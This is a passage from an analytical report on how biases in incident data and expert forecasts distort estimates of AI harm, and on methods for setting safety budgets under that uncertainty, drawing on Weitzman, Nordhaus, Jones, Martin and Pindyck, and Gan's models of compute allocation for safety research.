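Expected harm grows without limit as an estimate includes worse and worse outcomes, if the harm from those outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can happen under assumptions economists commonly make, and called the result the "dismal theorem".

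Economists have to estimate the spread of economic growth rates from limited data, so the true spread may be larger than it looks. They often leave out this uncertainty and model growth as a bell curve with a known spread. Including it gives the distribution a heavy tail, which puts more weight on extreme losses. The usual formulas for welfare also assume that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Weitzman proved that the heavy tail and this assumption together make one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption infinitely valuable, given any finite amount of data.

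The amount of data affects how severe outcomes must be before still worse ones add more to the expected loss. Suppose that each further tenfold drop in consumption makes the outcome ten times as harmful, and that the chance of *m* such drops is proportional to 1/m⁵. Three drops are then 7.6 times less likely than two but ten times as harmful, so they add more to the expected loss, and every further drop adds more still. With much more data, the chance might be proportional to 1/m³⁰. The additions would then start to grow only when consumption is below a ten-trillionth of today's level, which is far too little for anyone to survive.

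Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and ties it to a version of the value of a statistical life that covers civilisation as a whole. With his preferred degree of risk aversion, the share of consumption that society would pay to remove a catastrophe with probability *p* is

p × V/(1 + p × V),

where *V* is the value of survival in multiples of current consumption. For a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe and a *V* of 1,000, the answer is 83%. If *V* is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the answer is 33%. The infinity is gone, but the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. Halving the probability lowers the 83% only to 71%, because willingness to pay levels off at high stakes, as it does in Growiec and Prettner's model.

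The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem's conditions are too narrow for it to apply to many real risks, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and, at more length, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem assumes that having nothing is infinitely bad. Nordhaus finds this absurd because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it will hit the Earth has a million zeros after the decimal point.

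He also shows that a heavy tail isn't enough by itself. Suppose the chance that consumption falls to a fraction *c* of its former level, or lower, is proportional to c^α, and the harm is proportional to 1/c^(γ − 1), where γ measures risk aversion. The expected loss is finite as long as

γ < α + 1.

With α = 3 and γ = 2, each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before and ten times as harmful, so it adds a hundredth as much to the expected loss. If γ is 4, each fall is 1,000 times as harmful as the one before, so it adds just as much to the expected loss.

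To find realistic exponents, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimates an exponent of about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and about 2.3 for the deepest ones. Taking 3 as a rough value, he concludes that Weitzman's measure would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than people normally show. However, his formula and data seem to define the exponent differently. On a consistent definition, 4 is the threshold for the expected loss, while the threshold for Weitzman's measure is 3, or about 2.3 for the deepest disasters. That is still above Weitzman's value of 2, but not by much. The data also come from countries that could trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

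Nordhaus also criticises Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman estimated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper limits of 22 studies, which ignores the extra precision gained by combining their evidence. Nordhaus gives the example of one sample with 10 observations and another with 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives an upper limit of 0.02. Averaging the worst cases from several independent studies would inflate an estimate of AI risk in the same way.

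Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. His basic point, that scarce data leave the chance of the worst outcomes very uncertain, doesn't require an infinite loss.

Neither Weitzman nor Nordhaus analyses AI. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes but says, partly from intuition, that none of them worries him as much as climate change. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as one of several exotic possibilities worth watching. Weitzman's dismal theorem depends on data being scarce, and the scarcity is at least as severe for AI as for the climate. But the models of AI extinction by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner put a finite value on each life, so the expected loss is also finite.

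Even an infinite expected loss would not by itself justify unlimited spending. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids would not change the best policy, however much they added to the expected loss.

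## How several biases combine

An estimate of harm from AI usually contains several errors at once. A count of AI fraud may leave out victims who never noticed and victims who never complained, and include some frauds that didn't involve AI. The total error depends on the size of each error and on whether they affect the same events.

### Five losses of 30%

Suppose a harmful event must pass five steps to reach a public database, and 70% of the events that reach each step pass it (a made-up rate). Of 1,000 events, 700 remain after the first step, then 490, 343, 240 and finally 168. The database contains about 17% of the events, so the bias factor is about 6. Rates like these always multiply, because each applies only to the events that passed the previous step.

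Researchers often have a different kind of rate, the share of all harmful events that a filter removes. One study might find that victims fail to notice 30% of all harmful events, and another that 30% happen in countries whose news the database doesn't follow. Suppose five filters each remove 300 of 1,000 events. If they all remove the same 300, then 700 reach the database. If they mostly remove different events, none may reach it, because together the filters can remove all 1,000. The share of events that reach the database could therefore be anything from zero to 70%. It is 17% if the filters work independently.

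Mengesha and colleagues write that biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively", but they give no rates. Their examples suggest that several stages tend to filter out the same slow or private harms.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 events are dramatic and pass each filter 94% of the time, while the other 800 are private and pass each filter 64% of the time. Each filter by itself still passes 70% of all events. After all five, 147 dramatic events and 86 private ones remain, or 23% of the total. The bias factor is therefore 4.3, and multiplying the five separate rates, which implies a factor of 6, would overestimate the missing harm. The database would also overrepresent dramatic events, which would make up 63% of its entries but only 20% of all events.

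Assuming that safeguards fail independently when they don't makes an estimate of risk too low. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers multiply small probabilities of component failure, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. If three safeguards fail independently, each 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million times. But if a shared fault disables all of them once in a thousand times, the true risk is about 1,000 times as high.

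Shared faults are plausible in AI because many products use the same few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Kroll's group is writing about systems in use and rejects the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, but the arithmetic applies to any estimate that multiplies failure rates.

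The epidemiologists Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, work out how large a combined bias can get in a common kind of study, which compares the risk in two groups. They show that selective participation, unmeasured differences between the groups and measurement error can't together distort the comparison by more than the product of their separate limits.

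In one example, toddlers infected with HIV before birth were 6.75 times as likely as unexposed children to be severely underweight for their length. Under plausible assumptions, selective participation could inflate that ratio by a factor of at most 1.5, and unmeasured family differences by at most about 1.51. Together they could inflate it by at most 2.27, so the true ratio would be at least about 3, before allowing for chance. The actual bias could be much smaller. A bound like this would suit a comparison of two AI products better than an estimate of total harm.

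### From missing incidents to a smaller budget

Missing incidents directly lower an estimate of recurring losses. If a bank estimates its yearly losses from AI fraud by adding up known cases, but knows of only one case in six, its estimate will be about a sixth of its actual losses.

The estimated probability of a catastrophe doesn't fall in the same way, because forecasters may rely very little on incident counts. Suppose a forecaster who knew about every incident would put the risk at 1%, with 0.8 percentage points based on reasoning about future systems and 0.2 on the incident record. If the record contains only a sixth of the incidents, the forecast falls to about 0.83%. The bias factor is 1.2, and the best budget in Jones's model falls from 15.8% of GDP to 13.9%. Missing incidents would not affect the estimate of a forecaster who ignored the record.

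The next table assumes the opposite extreme, in which each 30% loss lowers the estimate by the full 30%. It compares Jones's model with the Gordon–Loeb ceiling.

| Steps that each lose 30% | Estimate when the true risk is 1% | Spending ceiling, as a share of the correct ceiling | Best share of GDP in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 70% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 49% | 8.1% |
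| 3 | 0.34% | 34% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.24% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 17% | 0 |

After all five losses, an organisation with a true expected loss of $10 million would cap its spending at about $620,000 instead of $3.7 million.

In Jones's model, each of the first four losses cuts the budget by about 4% of GDP, and the fifth removes the rest. Correcting only one of the five raises the budget from zero to just 0.2% of GDP, while correcting a second adds 4% of GDP. Someone who tested the corrections one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

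An error in the other direction can restore part of the budget. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 6 for one reason and too high by a factor of 2 for another, it is about a third of the true value, and the best budget is about 4% of GDP.

These shares come from Jones's model as it stands. With all ten years of cost included, they apply to risks ten times as high.

### Estimates that share evidence

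Suppose a test puts a model's success rate at a cyberattack at half of what the model can achieve. A journalist reports the result, and a forecaster relies on both the test and the article. All three estimates are then half the true rate, so averaging them leaves the bias factor at 2. Because the estimates repeat a single error, it would be wrong to multiply the errors to get a factor of 8 or to treat the agreement as confirmation. If three independent reports each favoured a high risk over a low one by 2 to 1, a reader who started at 50% should give the high risk a probability of 89%. If all three reports rest on the same test, the probability should be 67%.

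An error distorts an estimate more when it affects two of the factors being multiplied. An analyst who uses Anterola and colleagues' formula might respond to a misleadingly low test score by halving both the chance of success and the number of criminals expected to try. The estimate would then be a quarter of the true harm.

The same kind of error can cancel out in a ratio if it affects both numbers equally. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had 12 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, and that 4 million of them were harmful. Both numbers depend on OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning. If the true share were twice as high, both numbers would double, and the rate of harmful answers would still be one in three. A budget based on the total would be too small, but a comparison of the rate between two years would not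 change.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation fell from 2024 to 2025 while use grew. They draw the errors in harm and in exposure independently, but the two are partly the same error, so 58.6% may somewhat understate the evidence for that conclusion.

### When prevention hides the risk

Suppose a fraud filter costs $20 million a year and reduces yearly losses from $100 million to $10 million. A new manager sees that the filter costs twice as much as the current losses and cancels it. Losses then return to $100 million. The manager's $10 million figure was accurate for losses with the filter in place, but it has a bias factor of 10 as an estimate of losses without the filter.

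The $10 million would be the right figure if the manager were deciding whether to add a second filter to the first, because the second filter could prevent only the harm that remains.

Forecasts of catastrophe have the same ambiguity. Jones's baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on prevention, whereas survey respondents estimate the probability given whatever safety work they expect. If forecasters expect the best budget in his main case, 15.8% of GDP, and answer 0.67% instead of 1%, a government that uses their answer as the baseline will cut its budget to 11.5%. Forecasters will then raise their estimates, and if both sides keep adjusting, the budget will settle at about 12.2%.

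Prevention probably hides little of the catastrophic risk at present. Even if safety spending is 0.025% of GDP, which is a generous guess, Jones's formula implies that it removes less than a thousandth of the risk. Prevention could hide more if safety work is far more productive than he assumes, or if forecasters expect governments to spend heavily later. It probably hides a much larger share of everyday harm. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions about ordinary safety filters, measuring the extra cybercrime with the filters running would underestimate the harm without them by a factor of 1.7.

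Near misses can reveal some of this hidden risk. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording failures that people or software catch before they take effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while medical AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. If the fraud filter's records show it blocked $90 million of attempted theft, the manager has a reason to keep it, although some of the blocked payments may have been legitimate.

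Safety spending can also make a company's safety record look worse. Suppose a company cuts harmful events from 100 to 50 a year, and better monitoring raises the share it detects from 20% to 60%. The number of known events rises from 20 to 30, so a board that judged the safety team by that number would penalize it even though harmful events had fallen by half.

### Overrated safeguards

People can also overrate safeguards, and the effect on the budget depends on which ones. If they overrate the safeguards already in place, they underestimate the remaining risk and spend too little. Overrating a safeguard they could still buy makes it look like a better purchase than it is, which can offset an underestimate of the risk.

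In Jones's model, an underestimate of the risk can be fully offset by overestimating how much of it spending can remove, but not by overestimating how fast spending removes it. Suppose somebody believes the risk is 0.5% when it is really 1%. If they also believe that spending can remove all of the risk, when it can remove only half, the two errors cancel and they spend the correct 15.8% of GDP. Suppose instead that they are right about how much of the risk is removable, but think spending one year's GDP would eliminate 75% of the removable risk when it would eliminate only 50%. This doubles their estimate of the first dollar's effect, but it also makes a small budget seem sufficient. They spend 9.0%, hardly more than the 8.3% they would have spent if they had only underestimated the risk.

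Some evidence suggests that people overrate existing safeguards. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different standards, so the gap between the results doesn't show how much the underwriters overrate safeguards. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, which would benefit if other insurers took the risk more seriously. But if the underwriters are too optimistic, they will charge too little and require too few precautions, which adds to the effect of any missing incidents.

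A single piece of evidence can lead people to underestimate a danger and overrate the protection against it. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing cited a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker as sufficient proof that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

### Correcting the same gap twice

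Suppose victims report $1 billion of fraud, and a consumer agency correctly estimates that this is half of their losses, so it publishes a total of $2 billion. An analyst who knows about the underreporting, but not about the agency's correction, doubles the figure again. The resulting $4 billion is twice the actual losses.

Overlap between corrections is harder to see when one correction covers several steps. If a survey finds six times as many fraud victims as a database, that factor of six already includes cases missing because victims didn't complain, the press didn't cover them, or editors left them out. Multiplying by a separate factor for press coverage would count that loss twice. It would be right to multiply by a factor for victims who never noticed the fraud, because they couldn't report it in the survey either. Analysts can avoid most double corrections by writing down which steps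 each factor covers.

Expert forecasts pose a greater problem, because nobody can tell what the experts have already allowed for. A researcher who answers 1% may have already raised the number to account for unreported incidents. If a government then multiplies the answer by 6 for the same reason, it gets 6%. This double correction is as serious an error as the underestimate it was meant to fix, because it raises the best budget in Jones's model from zero to about 10% of GDP when all ten years of cost are included.

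The order of corrections can also affect the estimate. Smith and colleagues say researchers should correct biases in reverse order, starting with the one that arose last. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 AI-enabled frauds reach a database, and its editors then add 125 cases that didn't involve AI, for a total of 625. Subtracting the 125 and then doubling to account for the unrecorded half gives the correct 1,000. Doubling first and then subtracting gives 1,125, because the false cases are doubled too.

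### The price of averting several catastrophes

Adding up the amounts worth spending on separate risks can give the wrong budget, even if the estimate of each risk is perfect. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society would pay less to avert several catastrophes together than the sum of what it would pay to avert each one alone.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve whatever consumption is left. People can prevent one or both by giving up part of their consumption today and at that date. An extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poorer, as in Jones's model. They would give up 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe while still facing the other, but only 60% to prevent both. The figure for both is less than 80% because someone who has already given up 40% finds each further sacrifice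 more painful.

This can make it right not to prevent a catastrophe even though preventing it seems worth the cost. Suppose that preventing each of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, because people would give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe. But after paying for the first project, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than it costs, so their best choice is to prevent just one.

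The 40% also depends on the other catastrophe. Without it, people would be richer in the future and would pay only 33% to prevent the first. An analyst who studies each catastrophe in isolation and adds the results gets 67%, which is fairly close to the correct 60%. If the analyst allows for the other catastrophe but still adds the results, the answer rises to 80%, which is less accurate because the two errors had been partly offsetting each other.

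Martin and Pindyck apply a fuller model to seven dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not AI. In one version, the amounts society would pay to avert each danger alone sum to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven together. With stronger risk aversion, the sum is 91% and the amount for all seven together is 44%. They call their inputs rough and largely illustrative.

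Small projects can have the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical catastrophes and would pay up to 2% of consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck calculate that it should avert only 17. Similarly, separate agencies for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could each justify a budget of several percent of GDP and still recommend too much in total. At today's level of safety spending, simply adding up the separate recommendations is accurate enough.

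Their result that other dangers make each catastrophe more worth preventing applies to catastrophes that reduce consumption. Other extinction risks have the opposite effect, because surviving AI is worth less to people who may soon die of something else. Jones notes that his model can include such risks and that small ones would change little. A 10% chance of extinction from another cause would lower the optimal spending in his model from 15.8% to about 14.7% of GDP.

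### Has anyone measured the combined bias for AI?

No published study seems to have measured how the main biases combine in estimates of harm from AI. The closest figures each cover one part of the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues measured underreporting at a single step, disclosure to investors, among incidents that the press had already covered. They recorded what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so even a perfect correction to the incident count would not give the loss in dollars.

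Mengesha and colleagues compare harmful conversations with recorded cases, which covers every step at once. But bad answers are not equivalent to deaths and injuries, so the ratio of about a million between them should not be used as a bias factor.

Researchers could borrow methods from other fields. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error*, a study of deaths related to abortion, describes one. Researchers list the likely biases, choose a range of plausible sizes for each, and draw from those ranges thousands of times to see what the true figure might be. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* lists seven software tools that can handle more than one bias, together or in sequence.

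The software can't supply the missing numbers, though, and the result depends on how the errors are related. Suppose each of the five retention rates could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If the rates vary independently, high and low ones tend to balance, and the combined bias factor is between about 3.5 and 12 in 90% of draws. If all five are high or low together, that range widens to about 2 to 26. Nobody has the data to say which assumption is closer to the truth for AI incidents.

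A list of harmful events from sources other than the press would let researchers measure directly what share of events press-based counts miss, instead of multiplying a separate rate for each bias. Such a list could come from a shared database that Trout and colleagues want insurers to build, combining public incidents with policyholders' private records. The database would miss harm to people who hold no policy and make no claim, including most of the people a chatbot has harmed in private.

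## Correcting, bounding and deciding under biased estimates

Until such a list exists, anyone who sets a safety budget will partly have to guess how biased the estimates are. Capture-recapture, the fraud correction and the correction for reporting delays each address one error in one kind of data. Other methods apply to any estimate of harm, and one invented example can show how they work.

A company sells an AI assistant that pays bills for 10,000 small businesses. It asks them all whether they lost money last year because the assistant paid fake invoices. Only 2,000 reply, and 40 of those (2%) report losses, which average $5,000 each. If the other 8,000 had losses at the same rate and of the same average size, 200 businesses lost $1 million in total. A safeguard that would prevent all these losses costs $1.5 million a year, so it doesn't seem worth buying, even if the company cares about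 its customers' losses as much as its own.

### Putting a distribution on each bias

Quantitative bias analysis, which corrects an estimate thousands of times with randomly drawn biases, needs a plausible range for each bias. The company's survey has at least two. Businesses that lost money may be more or less likely to reply, so the company assumes that the loss rate among those that didn't reply is between half and twice the rate among those that did. Some businesses may also never notice that they paid a fake invoice. The company assumes that they notice between 50% and 100% of their losses. If *k* is the relative loss rate of the businesses that didn't reply and *r* is the share of losses that victims notice, then

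harm = ($0.2 million + $0.8 million × k) / r.

If all values in each range are equally likely and the two biases are independent, 95% of the corrected estimates fall between $0.75 million and $3.0 million. The average is $1.66 million, and the harm exceeds the price of the safeguard in 56% of draws. Buying the safeguard now looks slightly better than doing nothing.

Correcting for the two biases together gives an estimate of $1.6 million, which is above $1.5 million. Correcting for only one gives an estimate below $1.5 million. It is $1.2 million with only *k* in the middle of its range, and $1.33 million with only *r* in the middle of its range.

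Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, found that correcting for bias had a much larger effect in simulated data on breastfeeding and asthma. They built five biases into the data, and the uncorrected estimate missed the true effect by about half. Correcting any one bias left an error of about half or more, while correcting all five reduced it to about 5%. The researchers knew the size of each bias because they had set it themselves. In the real study that inspired the simulation, the joint correction changed the result only a little.

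Wijesuriya and colleagues point out that the size of a bias can't be estimated from the data that contain it. The ranges have to come from other studies, checks on a sample of the records, or experts. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* recommends that experts work through a checklist of possible problems in a study before marking a range for each bias on a scale. This should make them less likely to overlook a bias, but the ranges are still opinions, and they can change the decision. If the company had assumed that customers notice at least 80% of their losses, its estimate of the average harm would have been $1.34 million and the safeguard would have looked too expensive.

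The method doesn't require access to the original records. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* (Lash, 2007) used it on published results about weedkillers and cancer, without the participants' data. Outsiders could do the same with the percentages that AI developers publish.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used bias analysis to correct a large undercount of infections. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that the country had about 6.5 million infections by 18 April 2020, about 9 times the 721,245 confirmed, with a range from 3 to 20 times. Most of the gap came from people who were never tested, and about 14% came from inaccurate tests.

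### The range without assumptions

Analysts who do not want to guess the size of a bias can use partial identification, a method developed by the economist Charles Manski. It finds the range of answers consistent with the data under assumptions weak enough for most people to accept.

With no assumption about the 8,000 businesses that didn't reply, anywhere from none to all of them may have lost money. The total is then between 40 and 8,040 losses, or $0.2 million to $40.2 million at $5,000 each. Each added assumption narrows the range:

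| Assumption about the businesses that didn't reply | Harm |
|---|---|
| None | $0.2–40.2 million |
| They were no more likely to lose money than those that replied | $0.2–1.0 million |
| They were at least as likely to lose money | $1.0–40.2 million |
| They were between one and two times as likely | $1.0–1.8 million |

Under the second assumption, the company should reject the safeguard, even without knowing the exact harm. The other ranges all include $1.5 million, so they don't settle whether to reject it. All the ranges in the table depend on the replies being accurate. If businesses may have overlooked losses, even those that reported none could be victims, and the upper limit with no other assumptions rises to $50 million.

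Manski and Francesca Molinari used this approach in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020). They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was plausible when mostly sick people could get tests. Even so, they could say only that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected by 6 April 2020. They found a useful upper limit harder to obtain than a credible lower limit.

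A wide range can still rule out some claims. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) improved on these limits by making assumptions about who got tested and how accurate the tests were. The new limits showed quite early that Covid-19 was deadlier than flu, which some people doubted at the time. Stronger assumptions about who got tested narrowed the range much further but made it less believable.

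Records of AI harm also give a weak upper bound. Confirmed cases provide a minimum, but the maximum depends on how many people could have been harmed without anyone recording it. Without assumptions, the probability of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from zero to 100%, so partial identification can't replace judgment there.

### How large the bias must be

Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works backwards. The company asks how far its $1 million estimate would have to be from the truth before the safeguard became worth its price:

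break-even bias factor = cost of the safeguard / (estimated harm × share of the harm it prevents).

This gives 1.5 / (1 × 1) = 1.5. If the safeguard prevented only 60% of the losses, the factor would be 2.5.

The company can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. If victims notice only two thirds of their losses, that alone would make the estimate too low by a factor of 1.5. So would a loss rate among businesses that didn't reply about 1.6 times the rate among those that did. Neither seems far-fetched, so the company shouldn't reject the safeguard based on its first estimate.

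Break-even analysis is most useful when the break-even factor is extreme. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the factor would be 100, and no plausible bias could justify buying it. For Jones's 1% baseline risk, the factor is about 2.4, counting all ten years of costs. Estimates in the surveys of AI researchers and forecasters differ by more than that, so break-even analysis can't settle whether his model justifies any spending.

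### Harms without a price

Official cost-benefit analyses add up the effects of a policy in money. If officials can't put a price on a harm, they usually describe it in words and leave it out of the total, so a reader who looks only at the total treats the harm as zero.

Suppose the company's safeguard would also prevent 100 leaks of confidential records a year, and nobody knows what a leak costs. A calculation that leaves out the leaks shows $1 million of benefits against $1.5 million of costs, a net loss of $500,000. With break-even analysis, the company only has to judge whether preventing a leak is worth at least $5,000.

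The White House budget office's Circular A-4, which guides federal agencies in analysing regulations, advises them to use a break-even or "threshold" analysis when they can't quantify important effects. This advice dates from the 2003 version, which the Biden administration replaced in 2023 and President Trump ordered reinstated in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis to work out how many attacks an anti-terrorism rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. Regulators could do the same for rules against AI-assisted attacks.

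In its *Green Book*, the British Treasury calls the break-even level a "switching value" because the preferred option changes at that point. The Treasury also asks officials to record significant effects that they can't price.

Leaving out unpriced effects can make the case for safety spending look either weaker or stronger than it is. A rule that delays a medical AI system by six months may seriously harm patients, and if nobody has priced that harm, the rule looks better than it is. Officials therefore need to apply the same test to unpriced costs and unpriced benefits.

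### Choosing a budget from a range

Once analysts have a range, someone still has to choose a budget. The usual rule is expected value, under which the company in the example should pay up to $1.66 million for the safeguard.

Lashkari suggests that Jones's model might also allow for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. In his version, society finds the worst result each budget could have across all plausible probabilities of catastrophe, then chooses the budget whose worst result is least bad.

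A third rule minimises regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible in hindsight. The next table shows the highest price the company would pay for the safeguard under each of the three rules. The expected-value figure in the last row assumes a 50% chance that the safeguard works.

| What the company believes | Expected value | Smallest maximum regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
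| Harm is $0.75–3.0 million and the safeguard works | $1.66 million | $1.88 million | $3.0 million |
| Harm is $0.2–40.2 million and the safeguard works | Depends on the probabilities | $20.2 million | $40.2 million |
| Harm is $0.75–3.0 million, but the safeguard may do nothing | $0.83 million | $1.5 million | Zero |

Worst-case reasoning favours more spending when people are unsure how bad the danger is, but less when they are unsure whether the protection works, because in the worst case the company has paid for a useless safeguard. Under a worst-case rule, uncertainty about AI, which people often cite as a reason to spend heavily on safety, justifies doing so only if the spending has some guaranteed effect.

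The main objection to the rule is that it bases spending entirely on the most extreme estimate. Suppose nine forecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is 1.9%, which is too low to justify any spending in Jones's model when all ten years of cost count. A worst-case planner would act on the 10% and spend 15.8% of GDP. If the tenth forecaster alone lowered the estimate to 5%, the planner's budget would fall to 8.3% of GDP.

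A defender of the rule could argue for counting only plausible estimates, but whoever decides which estimates are plausible would then largely decide the budget. Minimising regret is less extreme, but it also depends on the ends of the range, as the second row of the table shows. Expected value uses all the estimates, but it needs probabilities, which may also be biased.

### Waiting to learn

A company or government may also be able to wait for better evidence. Gan summarises two economic models with different conclusions about how fast to adopt a technology. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, society learns about the technology's dangers over time, and gradual adoption is best. Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about the harms by using the technology.

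A small example shows why the source of the learning matters. A new AI product would bring $5 million of benefits in its first year and $25 million after that. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case a full release would cause $100 million of irreversible harm.

| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Release it now | $10 million |
| Wait a year, during which research shows whether it is dangerous | $20 million |
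| Wait a year and learn nothing | $5 million |
| Release it to a tenth of customers for a year, which shows whether it is dangerous | $18.5 million |

Waiting is best if research can reveal the danger, but a limited release is much better than waiting if only use can reveal it. The best choice also depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. If it could withdraw a dangerous product after a year, having caused only $20 million of harm, a full release now would be worth $21 million, more than any option in the table.

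These arguments concern the pace of adoption, and their implications for safety spending are different. If adoption should wait for research, that is a reason to fund the research now. But the same logic can justify postponing an expensive safeguard until there is evidence that it works, if the danger is small in the meantime. Postponing is riskier when the safeguard takes years to build.

### Uncertain returns to safety research

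In autumn 2026, the economist Li Gan published two papers on how a regulator should act when nobody knows how well safety research works. Both use a scenario based on the judgments of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months. In this scenario, the chance of losing control of AI during that time is 75% if development proceeds at full speed.

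Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a monthly ceiling of roughly 5%. The regulator also wants to promise that no advance in AI will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months at full computing power isn't enough, and no policy can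 keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that does keep them, as long as research is at least 69% as productive as in the scenario. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The paper doesn't settle whether any policy would work if research is between 57% and 69% as productive.

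The regulator has to plan for the lowest research productivity it can't rule out, so better evidence reduces what customers lose under the promises. If that lower limit is 69% of the productivity in the scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the policy, and they get no service for the first 30 months. If the evidence rules out anything below the scenario's productivity, another version of the policy reduces the loss to 4.1%. But if research is exactly as productive as in the scenario, this version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% under the first.

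In the paper's model, overestimating the productivity of safety research by a factor of 2 does more damage than underestimating the danger by the same factor. The paper doesn't mention this result, which comes from applying its formulas to biased estimates. If the final model is twice as dangerous as the regulator thinks, the two limits on productivity rise from 57% and 69% to about 67% and 79%. A regulator that had counted on the scenario's full productivity could still keep both promises by putting more computing power into safety. If research is only half as productive as the regulator thinks, it can't keep them under any policy.

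Slowing AI development can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because people then spend longer with dangerous systems and gain no protection. Gan finds that, in that case, fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making laboratories do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points. But a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous stages faster.

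The timing of safety work also matters. If knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones, the best time for a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety research is at the beginning, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge becomes useless along the way and stronger models make research three times as productive, the best time to start is after about nine months. But even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than starting at once, so a regulator that didn't know which case applied would lose little by starting early.

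In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan examines how much a regulator loses by fixing shares of computing power before it knows how safety research works. Gan tests 13 ways safety research might work and looks for the rule with the smallest maximum regret. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen rule is within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would achieve.

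If safety research makes AI more capable, the largest regret is 5.9 points in the main version. Such research speeds up development and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew this could require more of it. Finding out whether safety research has this effect would eliminate the regret, but finding out whether it is weak would not reduce it.

The two papers' conclusions about the value of measuring how productive safety research is therefore seem to conflict. The difference comes from what the regulator has committed to. A regulator that promises a level of safety needs to know how much research will achieve it. A regulator with a fixed budget will spend all of it however productive research is, and that productivity affects the result much more than it affects the best way to divide the money. Neither paper includes the cost of gathering the evidence, and that evidence may never be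 precise.

### Paying for better measurement

Information is worth money to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. The company with the bill-paying assistant would buy the $1.5 million safeguard on the basis of its bias analysis. There is a 44% chance that the true harm is lower than that, in which case the company will have overspent by an average of $368,000. Knowing the exact harm in advance would therefore be worth

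0.44 × $368,000 ≈ $161,000 a year.

No study of the harm is worth more than this to the company, however good it is.

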